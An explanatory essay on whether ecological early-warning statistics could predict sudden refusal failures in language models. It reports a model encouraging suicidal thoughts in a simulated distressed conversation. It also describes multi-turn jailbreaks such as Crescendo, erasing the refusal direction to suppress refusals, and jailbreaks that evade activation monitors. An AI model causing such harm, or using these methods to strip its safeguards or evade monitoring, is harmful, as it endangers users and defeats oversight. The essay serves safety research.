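# Can internal signals warn before a language model's safeguards abruptly collapse?

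## Refusal, jailbreaks and the inside of a language model

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants on these models also train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A refusal failure occurs when a safety-trained model complies with a request it learned to refuse, and a jailbreak is an input or conversation that causes such a failure. Some of these failures are sudden. Ecologists and climate scientists also study sudden collapses, and small statistical changes in their measurements precede some of them. It is an open question whether similar changes precede refusal failures.

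Over a long conversation, a user might keep pressing a model for the same forbidden thing, and the model might refuse for nine turns and comply on the tenth. The ninth refusal may look just like the first to the user. Was anything measurable inside the model changing between those refusals, and could someone watching it have known by turn seven or eight that the model would comply?

The case is simplified, but real ones come close. *From Drift to Snap*, a student's write-up on the forum LessWrong, covers 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 of them, and 20 of those showed a sharp break, most often near turn 10. More than half of the 26 dialogues tested only a ban on contractions such as "don't", so the evidence about safety is thin. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a slower change in Llama 3.3 70B as it talked with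 a simulated user in emotional distress. A number computed from the model's internals, which roughly measures how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character, fell gradually before the model encouraged suicidal thoughts. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports both a steady drift away from refusal-related representations and abrupt transitions.

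### From text to activations

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a stack of layers. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the list at token position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out some technical details, each layer then does two things:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

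The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the current token and all earlier ones. The MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. Both steps add to the list without overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means this vector at one layer and one token position. It has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion version. A conversation of a few thousand tokens, processed through a few dozen layers, yields hundreds of millions of numbers. Much of the research below tries to find the one or two worth plotting.

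After the last layer the model gives every token $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_k$, and the software draws the next token at random with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. At low temperatures the top-scoring token nearly always wins, and at zero it always does (greedy decoding). Suppose only two first tokens are in play, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a helpful answer, and the refusal leads by 2 points. At $T = 1$ the model starts to comply about one time in eight; at $T = 0.3$, about one time in 800. So the same model with the same prompt can refuse on one run and comply on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four mid-sized models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts drew different verdicts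 (refused, partly answered, answered) on different runs.

### Refusal and the ways around it

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue almost anything. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. *DART* (2026) summarises two reasons Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 for why fine-tuning leaves gaps: training for helpfulness can override training for safety, and safety training may not carry over to kinds of input it did not cover.

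*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several types of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, which are strings, usually meaningless to a human reader, that an optimisation program appends to a request; rewrites that use persuasion; iterated attempts, in which an attacker keeps adjusting the prompt; obfuscation, such as hiding the request in computer code; and multi-turn conversations. Multi-turn jailbreaks matter most here because they can have turns before and after the safeguards fail. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes one such attack, Crescendo, in which the user moves in steps small enough that no single turn looks unsafe, and the harmful content arrives only once enough shared context has built up.

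*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers some evidence of how Crescendo affects activations. It compared a model's activations when the model received the full conversation with those when it received only the last turn. The activations for the last turn alone formed a separate cluster. With the full conversation, they stayed in the region typical of benign requests, even while the model was writing what the attacker wanted. If this pattern is general, a monitor that relies on activations starting to look dangerous might never raise an alarm.

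### The refusal direction

Most attempts to reduce refusal to a single number go back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They collected 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran a model on each, and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction. (Chat software wraps every user message in fixed marker tokens, and these final markers are where the model has read the whole request but not yet begun its reply.) Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

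$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This gives one candidate vector for every layer and marker position. The researchers kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts, judged by the effect of altering it. That vector, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. The projection $\hat{r}^\top x$ measures how far an activation $x$ lies along this direction, and it is the obvious quantity to plot turn by turn.

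Subtracting averages always gives some vector, so the main evidence that this one affects refusal comes from interventions. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction everywhere in the model by replacing each activation $x$ with $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$, and refusal of 100 harmful test requests dropped steeply. When they added $r$ to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests, including one to list the health benefits of yoga. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In one small model, an adversarial suffix lowered harmful requests' projection onto the direction to about the level of harmless ones.

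They called the work more of an existence proof than a study of the best extraction method, and they allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal as such. Their method leaves this ambiguous because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests, so comparing harmful with harmless requests also compares refused with accepted ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also subtracts averages but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them, so it uses the same name for a different contrast.

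### Several directions, and harm apart from refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for vectors that raise refusal when added and abolish it when removed, rather than averaging. They found cones of such vectors, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. Any mixture of a cone's basis vectors with non-negative weights also controls refusal. Erasing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, so being at right angles did not show that two directions were separate mechanisms. They therefore looked for directions that leave each other's projections unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than erasing the original single direction.

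Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding any one of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly affected how it refused. The effects of removing directions were less uniform, and with the safety direction removed, the model still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests in several non-safety categories. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports compatible findings, with a dominant direction shared by safety refusals and "I don't know"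 refusals, and parts specific to each.

In some newer models, even a dominant refusal direction is hard to find. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, erasing the best-behaved candidate direction reversed 4 percent of refusals. Erasing another removed 88 percent, but only by making the output incoherent. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Pushing its activations away from refusal reversed 39 percent of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70 percent when they deleted the reasoning, and 94 percent when the model wrote new reasoning with the push applied. Part of that model's refusal is therefore in the written reasoning, and a projection computed from activations at one token would miss it.

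Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. They read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the instruction. To tell the two apart, they added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. According to the group's forum summary of the same title, pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal result is weaker evidence, because a model pushed towards refusing might also answer "No". But they also found jailbreaks that lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, so a model can represent a request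 as harmful and still grant it.

Chua and colleagues sorted jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B by their effects on these two signals, harmfulness and refusal. Successful attacks that gave the model a persona left harmfulness high and suppressed refusal. Attacks that hid the request in code suppressed both. When successful attacks rewrote the request, harmfulness fell below its normal level and the refusal projection stayed active, yet the model complied. This fits poorly with any account in which the refusal direction alone determines whether the model complies, and someone monitoring only that projection would have missed these attacks. In the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals came back strongly once the model was writing the harmful reply.

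### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples and outputs a probability $1/(1+e^{-(w^\top x + b)})$ that, say, the request is harmful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to studies of grammar in neural networks from about 2015 on, and warn that finding information in a network supports only limited conclusions. A good probe score shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. In *Minionese*, for example, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful prompts into 18 languages. For languages such as Turkish and Hindi, their probes still separated harmful from harmless requests well, even under conditions where the models often complied. A probe can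 also find a different direction from a difference of averages. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two for a model's refusals to answer factual questions, and found that the difference of averages had also picked up the topic of the questions.

Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen vector $r$ to a model's activations $x$ while it runs: $x' = x + \alpha r$. The sign of $\alpha$ sets the direction of the push, and its size sets the strength. Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, which a probe cannot do because it only reads activations. Strengths are not comparable between models (Joad and colleagues needed $\alpha = 100$ in one and 2.5 in another), and a large enough push ruins the output, so a change in behaviour under heavy steering is weak evidence of what the direction does. Researchers can also use a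 related intervention as a safeguard, by holding the projection onto a direction within a safe range. *The Assistant Axis* reports that, in the conversation with the distressed user, this led the model to suggest gently that the user seek out other people as well.

### Abrupt, a bifurcation, predictable

A model that suddenly gives in at turn ten has not necessarily passed a tipping point, and even a tipping point may not be preceded by warning signs.

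A safeguard failure is abrupt when the model refuses for a long stretch and then stops refusing within a turn or a few tokens. This can happen without any sudden change inside the model. Ifebi and colleagues model refusal as a threshold, with the model refusing whenever the projection $\hat{r}^\top x$ exceeds some value $\tau$. Even if the projection falls by the same small amount every turn, the model stops refusing on the turn when it crosses $\tau$.

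A failure is a bifurcation if the system had a stable state, one it returned to after small disturbances, and a slowly changing condition (the control parameter) reached a point where this state disappeared or lost its stability. A failure is predictable if someone with access to the activations could raise an alarm before the first harmful token or turn, rather than detect the failure once it has begun.

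Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) show in *Early warning signals* that abrupt shifts, bifurcations and warning signals do not always occur together in ecology. A large outside shock or a chance fluctuation can flip an ecosystem without a bifurcation, and a single adversarial suffix or an unlucky draw at temperature 1 might do the same to a model. A bifurcation can also be gradual. When experimenters cut the food of a population of water fleas past the critical point, the stable population size shrank smoothly to zero. Other bifurcations are abrupt but show no critical slowing down, the lengthening recovery from small disturbances on which the classic warnings rely. In one simulated food chain, the top predator died out without any earlier change in the variance of any species' numbers.

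A collapse can be predicted without a bifurcation, too. In the threshold example, anyone plotting the projection could extend the line to predict the turn on which the model would comply, although no stable state was lost. *From Drift to Snap* describes its sharp breaks as "a bifurcation event", but their sharpness cannot establish that, because a steady slide across a threshold would look equally sharp in the transcript.

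## How a system slows down before a tipping point

Fluctuations before a failure may help distinguish a bifurcation from a steady decline. According to *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, the closer a system is to a bifurcation, the longer it takes to return to its stable state after a disturbance. This is the general rule behind critical slowing down, and the slower recovery changes the fluctuations.

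Ecologists often call the point of collapse a tipping point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it generically as a state in which a small change in a system's parameters can significantly change its properties. The paper adds that many definitions also require the change to be abrupt and irreversible. The simplest equation that behaves this way has one variable and one parameter.

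### The fold bifurcation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - x^2$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, such as the size of a population, and $r$ is the control parameter. When $r$ is positive, $x$ stops changing at two values, $\sqrt{r}$ and $-\sqrt{r}$. The first is stable because $x$ falls back from slightly above it, where $x^2$ exceeds $r$, and rises from slightly below it. The second is unstable because $x$ rises towards $\sqrt{r}$ from just above it and falls without end from just below it. If a disturbance pushes $x$ below $-\sqrt{r}$, the system does not recover.

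As $r$ slowly decreases, the two values move closer together, and at $r = 0$ they meet and vanish, which is called a fold bifurcation. Once $r$ is negative, $x$ falls from any starting point. The collapse is sudden even though $r$ changes smoothly.

To find out how fast the system recovers, write $x = \sqrt{r} + y$, where $y$ is a small deviation from the stable state. Substituting gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r - (\sqrt{r} + y)^2 = -2\sqrt{r}\,y - y^2$$

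For small $y$ the last term is negligible, so the solution is approximately $y(t) = y(0)\,e^{-2\sqrt{r}\,t}$ and the recovery rate is $\lambda = 2\sqrt{r}$. At $r = 1$ a deviation shrinks to 37 percent of its size in half a time unit. At $r = 0.01$ this takes five time units, and at $r = 0$ the pull back towards the stable state is gone.

Usually nobody can watch a single clean recovery, because small random disturbances keep arriving. Adding them to the equation gives $dy = -\lambda y\,dt + \sigma\,dW$, where $dW$ is random noise with no memory and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Suppose the fluctuations have settled to a steady variance $V$. Over a short interval $dt$, the pull multiplies the variance by about $1 - 2\lambda\,dt$, and the noise adds $\sigma^2 dt$. For $V$ to stay constant, the loss $2\lambda V\,dt$ must equal the gain $\sigma^2 dt$, so

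$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda} = \frac{\sigma^2}{4\sqrt{r}}$$

The autocorrelation follows in the same way. After an interval $\Delta t$, a fraction $e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$ of the old deviation remains, and the noise that has arrived since is unrelated to it. The correlation between two measurements taken $\Delta t$ apart is therefore

$$\rho(\Delta t) = e^{-2\sqrt{r}\,\Delta t}$$

With measurements every half time unit, the numbers are:

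| $r$ | Stable state | Recovery rate | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.25\sigma^2$ | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | $0.5\sigma^2$ | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | $2.5\sigma^2$ | 0.90 |

Most of the increase in variance comes late. At $r = 0.25$ the system has gone three quarters of the way from $r = 1$ to the collapse, but its variance has only doubled. An alarm set to trigger when the variance triples would not go off until $r$ had fallen to about 0.11.

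The stable state also moves in this equation, from 1 down to 0.1, so a plot of $x$ would show the change. The indicators are more useful where the average moves less. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) report in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that a population can approach such a threshold without a substantial drop in its density.

Measurements on a language model come in steps, one per token or per turn, so a discrete version is more convenient. Let $x(t)$ now stand for the deviation from the stable state at step $t$:

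$$x(t+1) = \varphi\,x(t) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{variance of } x = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise added at each step, and $\varphi$ is the fraction of a deviation that survives one step. $\varphi$ equals the lag-1 autocorrelation and corresponds to $e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$ in the continuous version. When $\varphi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of a deviation left after five steps rises from 3 to 59 percent, and the system's variance rises from $1.3\sigma^2$ to $5.3\sigma^2$. The bifurcation is at $\varphi = 1$.

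A system can also slow down when no collapse is coming. Take $dx/dt = rx - x^2$, which has a stable state at $x = r$ and a recovery rate of $r$. As $r$ falls towards zero, recovery slows, but the stable state shrinks smoothly to zero without a jump. This is a transcritical bifurcation, which Dai and colleagues think probably explains the gradual decline of the starved water fleas. In an appendix, van Nes and Scheffer point out that slowing down accompanies several other bifurcations too, including one at which a steady system starts to oscillate. It can even happen near a threshold where the system only becomes more sensitive to changing conditions. So slowing down before a refusal failure would not by itself establish a fold, or even a bifurcation.

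### Hysteresis

The equation $dx/dt = r - x^2$ has no second stable state for a collapsing system to settle into. Real systems often do settle into one, and stay there even when conditions improve. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* gives the example of cod and other fish in the Northwest Atlantic, whose stocks collapsed in the 1990s and have shown few signs of recovery despite a 30-year fishing moratorium. The article describes this as a likely case of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions.

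A model that Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, used for their simulations shows how this works. A resource such as pasture, with biomass $x$, grows until it runs out of room, and animals graze it at a rate set by $c$. With their parameter values, and leaving out the noise, the equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\left(1 - \frac{x}{10}\right) - c\,\frac{x^2}{x^2+1}$$

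As grazing increases, the biomass declines gradually until $c$ reaches about 2.604, where a fold bifurcation makes it drop from about 4.8 to about 0.4. Lowering $c$ to 2.5 does not restore the biomass, because the overgrazed state is also stable at that level. The equation's other fold is at about 1.79, and the pasture recovers only once $c$ falls that low. Between 1.79 and 2.60, the pasture can be in either state, depending on its history.

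Hysteresis helps distinguish a bifurcation from a simple threshold. In the threshold account of refusal, if the projection depends only on present conditions, refusal should return at the same point where it failed once those conditions are restored. A different return point would suggest that two stable states exist over some range, provided the control parameter actually returned to its old value. Living systems also complicate the test because they change while it is under way. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (Faassen, Veraart and colleagues, 2015), a laboratory study, found that adaptation can drastically alter how such a system responds to management.

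### What the formulas assume

The derivation assumes a stable state, which some systems don't have. Suppose a refusal projection falls by the same amount every turn, with random disturbances added and nothing pulling it back. The disturbances then accumulate from the first turn, which is the case $\varphi = 1$. Autocorrelation would be high throughout, so a high value would not indicate that a collapse was near.

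The control parameter also has to change slowly compared with the recovery. At $r = 0.01$ a deviation takes five time units to shrink to 37 percent, so the formulas hold only if $r$ barely moves over a period several times as long. The recovery time grows without limit as the bifurcation approaches, so any steady rate of change eventually becomes too fast, and the variance then lags behind the value in the formula. Dakos and colleagues say that the warnings work only when conditions move slowly towards a bifurcation, which rules out cases where outside forcing changes faster than the system can respond.

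Noise has to be small relative to the distance to the unstable state. At $r = 0.01$ that distance is 0.2, and the formula gives fluctuations with a standard deviation of about $1.6\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.01, the typical fluctuation covers less than a tenth of the distance. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the typical fluctuation covers most of the distance, and the system would probably have jumped past the unstable state earlier.

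Dakos and colleagues simulated such a noisy case with their grazing model. They made the noise five times as strong, added a random inflow of biomass, and raised the grazing rate over 10,000 time steps. After about step 2,000, the biomass began to jump back and forth between the two states, a pattern ecologists call flickering. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000, then fell just as the shift was becoming permanent, because by then the biomass spent most of its time in the overgrazed state.

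The noise also has to stay about equally strong. If outside disturbances grow, the variance grows with them, even in a system that is not losing stability. The autocorrelation is unaffected because its formula does not contain $\sigma$. For this reason Dakos and colleagues recommend combining indicators, though they accept that this cannot prevent missed alarms.

The sampling interval also matters. If measurements in the worked example are 5 time units apart instead of 0.5, the autocorrelation is practically zero at $r = 1$, still below 0.01 at $r = 0.25$, and 0.37 at $r = 0.01$. The rise would not show until the system was very close to collapse. Dakos and colleagues advise sampling at intervals shorter than the system's slowest recovery time.

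The last assumption probably matters most for a language model, whose activations have thousands of coordinates. At a fold, recovery normally slows along a single direction, and other directions can stay as stable as before. Suppose that the component $u$ recovers at the rate $2\sqrt{r}$ and an unrelated component $v$ always recovers at the rate 3, with equally strong noise in each. A monitor records the mixture $m = au + bv$, whose variance is

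$$\frac{a^2\sigma^2}{4\sqrt{r}} + \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{6}$$

Let $r$ fall from 1 to 0.01 again. If the monitor records only $u$, the measured variance grows tenfold. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, it grows by 13 percent, which would be easy to miss in real data. So a flat reading on one projection could mean that nothing is weakening, or that the projection captures too little of the direction that is weakening.

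### From a series to a warning

In practice nobody knows $r$ or $\sigma$, and researchers have only a series of measurements. Dakos and colleagues described a procedure for analysing such series and tested it on the grazing model with weak noise, where they knew a fold was coming. They raised the grazing rate from 1 to just past the critical value over 1,000 time steps. The biomass collapsed at about step 970, and they analysed the points before the collapse.

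They first checked that the points were evenly spaced with none missing, since autocorrelation compares each value with the one before, and filling gaps by interpolation can itself create correlation. Then they removed the trend, because neighbouring values in a declining series resemble each other and the decline alone could produce a high autocorrelation. To do this, they smoothed the series, using a width of 10 percent of its length, and subtracted the result, which left the fluctuations around the trend. Too much smoothing leaves part of the trend in, while too little removes the slow fluctuations that the method is meant to detect.

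Next they took a window of 485 points, half the length of the series, and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation and the standard deviation of the fluctuations inside it. They moved the window forward and repeated the calculation until they reached the end. This turns the original series into a new one for each indicator. To measure whether an indicator was rising, they used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of its values:

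$$\tau = \frac{(\text{pairs where the later value is higher}) - (\text{pairs where it is lower})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means that the indicator rose at every step, and a tau near 0 means that it had no overall trend. The autocorrelation had a tau of 0.944, so the later value was higher in about 97 percent of the pairs of measurements.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points. An indicator therefore drifts smoothly even in a series whose statistical properties stay constant, and a smooth drift easily produces a large tau, positive or negative. To account for this, Dakos and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model with constant properties to the detrended data and used it to generate 1,000 surrogate series of the same length, with similar correlations but no approaching bifurcation. They then checked how often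 the surrogates produced a trend as strong as the real one by chance.

The probability was 0.001 or less for autocorrelation and 0.073 for the standard deviation, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. For skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, it was 0.8. So one of the two main indicators gave a doubtful result even with nearly a thousand evenly spaced points from a simulated system that did pass through a fold. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other window lengths and smoothing widths, the trend in autocorrelation persisted in every case, but the trend in the standard deviation sometimes turned negative when the smoothing followed the data too closely.

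The demonstration is also limited as a model for monitoring because Dakos and colleagues knew when the collapse happened and cut the series there. Someone watching a live system has to decide at each step whether the trend so far justifies an alarm. Long windows also average old conditions with new ones, which weakens a signal that comes mostly at the end. Short windows react faster but give noisier estimates. In a ten-turn conversation with one measurement per turn, a window half the length of the series would hold five points, too few for a usable autocorrelation estimate.

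### Yeast, cyanobacteria and a lake

Dai and colleagues ran the cleanest test, on budding yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so they feed partly on sugar released by their neighbours. They grow about 40 percent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, and a population that becomes too sparse can die out. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each culture, for example one part in 750, into fresh medium. This dilution acted like a death rate and served as the control parameter.

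They first mapped the bifurcation directly by starting cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the yeast always survived. From 500 to 1,600, cultures that started above a critical density settled at a stable density, and those that started below it went extinct. The critical and stable densities moved closer together as dilution increased, as $-\sqrt{r}$ and $\sqrt{r}$ do in the equation. Above that range of dilution factors, every culture collapsed. A one-day shock of added salt also had the predicted effect: cultures at low dilution recovered, and those at higher dilution died out.

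To measure the indicators, they let at least 46 replicate populations settle at each dilution factor and tracked their densities for five days. The standard deviation more than doubled as the populations approached the bifurcation, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. Both began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000. The autocorrelation time, which in theory is $1/\lambda$, rose from under two days to more than a week once the factor passed 1,200. For daily measurements, this means the lag-1 autocorrelation rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Skewness showed no systematic change. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* later reproduced these results from the same data, which supports the calculations but is not a second experiment.

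This is strong evidence that the mathematics describes a living system, but weaker evidence that anyone could use it to predict a particular collapse. Dai and colleagues compared groups of populations held at fixed dilution factors, so the forcing was as slow as it could be, and they could pool data from dozens of copies of the same system. Jeff Gore, whose laboratory ran the experiment, called it "the simplest case you could possibly imagine" in MIT News' *From yeast, researchers learn how populations collapse* (2012).

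Even in yeast, the exact tipping point is hard to locate. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes a later experiment in which the population was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600. To narrow that range, the researchers had to fit a growth model, which put the tipping point at about 1,505. Slowing down added to the difficulty, because a population takes longer to show whether it is stable as it gets closer to the tipping point.

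Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, measured recovery directly. They grew cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, under light strong enough to inhibit their growth. Beyond a critical light level, the population collapses. After small disturbances, the cultures recovered more slowly the closer they were to that level, over a large range of conditions. Autocorrelation in the undisturbed fluctuations also rose, so the indirect measure agreed with the direct one. Dai and colleagues note that this experiment, unlike theirs, did not determine the tipping point directly. Veraart and colleagues wrote that random fluctuations rule out predicting when a collapse will come, and suggested using the indicators to rank systems from resilient to fragile. For language models, the equivalent would be a way to tell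 which conversations are fragile, without predicting the turn on which refusal will fail.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment outside the laboratory that changed the food web of an entire lake. The lake is one of two small neighbouring lakes in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan (Seekell, 2023). Small plankton-eating fish dominated it, and it held only 39 adult largemouth bass, their predators. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and two batches of 15 the following summer. By late August 2009 the bass had produced nearly 1,300 young. The team left the other lake, where bass already dominated, unchanged as a reference. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

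The researchers tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, because it responds strongly to changes in the food web and is easy to measure often. They calculated the indicators for each day from the previous 28 days of data. Variance in the manipulated lake was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times far above that of the reference lake. Autocorrelation was close to 1 from about the end of June to early August 2009, more than a year before the change was complete. The reference lake had the same weather, so weather is an unlikely explanation.

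Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal, with slow forcing, frequent sampling and a lake for comparison. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may be impractical for many threatened ecosystems.

The lake also fits the theory less closely than the yeast does. The team did not know the mechanism of the shift, and algae and zooplankton went through large swings while the food web reorganised. Swings lasting several weeks could raise both variance and autocorrelation in a 28-day window even if recovery around a stable state had not slowed. The signals came before the shift ended, but after the food web had started to change. A monitor meant to stop a harmful reply would have to raise its alarm before the failure began.

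## Abrupt changes that give no statistical warning

Experimenters changed the conditions of the yeast and the cyanobacteria slowly, with only small disturbances, before the populations collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation rise reliably only when change is slow and disturbances are small, and only if the observer measures something that is losing stability. Otherwise these indicators may stay flat, rise too late or even fall before a sudden change.

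*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides sudden changes into three kinds. Bifurcation-induced tipping includes the fold. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state moves faster than the system can follow.

All three kinds of abrupt change occur in one simple model of the Earth's average temperature, in which ice reflects sunlight and a planet that cools too far freezes over. Slowly reducing the sunlight removed the warm state. With the sunlight held constant, strong noise pushed the planet out of the warm state. The third kind depended on how quickly the relationship between temperature and the planet's reflectivity changed. When the strength of that relationship moved between the same two settings at a rate of 0.18 per year, the temperature returned to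 the warm state, but at 0.19 it never did.

### Jumps caused by noise

A ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys is the usual picture of a noise-induced transition. Let the height of the landscape at position $x$ be

$$U(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

The ball rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope, while noise of strength $D$ shakes it:

$$dx = (x - x^3)\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW$$

The valley floors are at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, and a ridge at $x = 0$ rises 0.25 above them. The recovery rate in either valley is the curvature of its floor, which is 2. Kramers' formula gives the average time the ball waits before it crosses to the other valley, as long as the noise is weak compared with the height of the ridge:

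$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(1)\,|U''(0)|}}\;e^{\Delta U/D} = \sqrt{2}\,\pi\,e^{1/(4D)}$$

Here $\Delta U$ is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, and $U''$ is the curvature. Because $D$ is in the exponent, the average wait is very sensitive to noise, falling from about 660 time units at $D = 0.05$ to about 54 at $D = 0.1$. The recovery rate is 2 in both cases, so the autocorrelation near the valley floor is the same. The variance there is about $D/2$, so it is larger in the noisier system, but it has no trend in either system.

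The timing of the crossing is close to memoryless. At $D = 0.05$, the ball has about a 10 percent chance of crossing in the next 66 time units, whether it has been in its valley for a hundred units or ten thousand. The derivation of critical slowing down assumed a changing control parameter and noise too weak to carry the system across the boundary, but here the parameter is fixed and the noise is strong enough to carry the ball across.

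Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, compared the two situations in simulations of this landscape. In one, they slowly tilted it so that the ball's valley would disappear at a fold after 900 time units. Variance and autocorrelation both rose, and the ball jumped shortly before the fold, once the remaining ridge was low compared with the noise. In the other, they kept the landscape fixed, made the noise 2.5 times as strong, and waited for the ball to jump. Kramers' formula gives an average wait of about 13,000 time units at that noise level. Neither variance nor autocorrelation rose in the 900 time units before the jump.

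They then looked for the same signals in a Greenland ice core. During the last ice age, the climate repeatedly jumped between a cold and a warmer state, in jumps known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Variance and autocorrelation did not rise significantly before any of them. The times between events also fitted an exponential distribution, as expected for chance events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that noise had caused the jumps, and that such jumps have "very limited predictability".

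The absence of warning signals is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. Ditlevsen and Johnsen acknowledge that a rise in autocorrelation is hard to detect with statistical significance, so a real rise could go undetected in an ice core. Boettiger and colleagues point out that in 2013 Cimatoribus and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same events. A flat reading before a language model's refusals fail would be similarly ambiguous.

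Ditlevsen and Johnsen also insist that only a rise in both variance and autocorrelation counts as a warning. Near a stable state, the variance divided by the correlation time equals half the squared noise strength, whatever the recovery rate. If the noise stays constant, a loss of stability must therefore raise both indicators. The mathematics is sound, but the rule is strict in practice. It would have missed the fold in the grazing simulation with weak noise, where only the autocorrelation showed a significant trend.

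Growing noise raises the variance but not the autocorrelation, and it can itself cause a jump because stronger noise shortens the average wait for one. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* distinguishes this from strong but constant noise, which gave no consistent warning in its simulations. The paper found no critical slowing down before market crashes, but suggests that rising variability could still signal risk.

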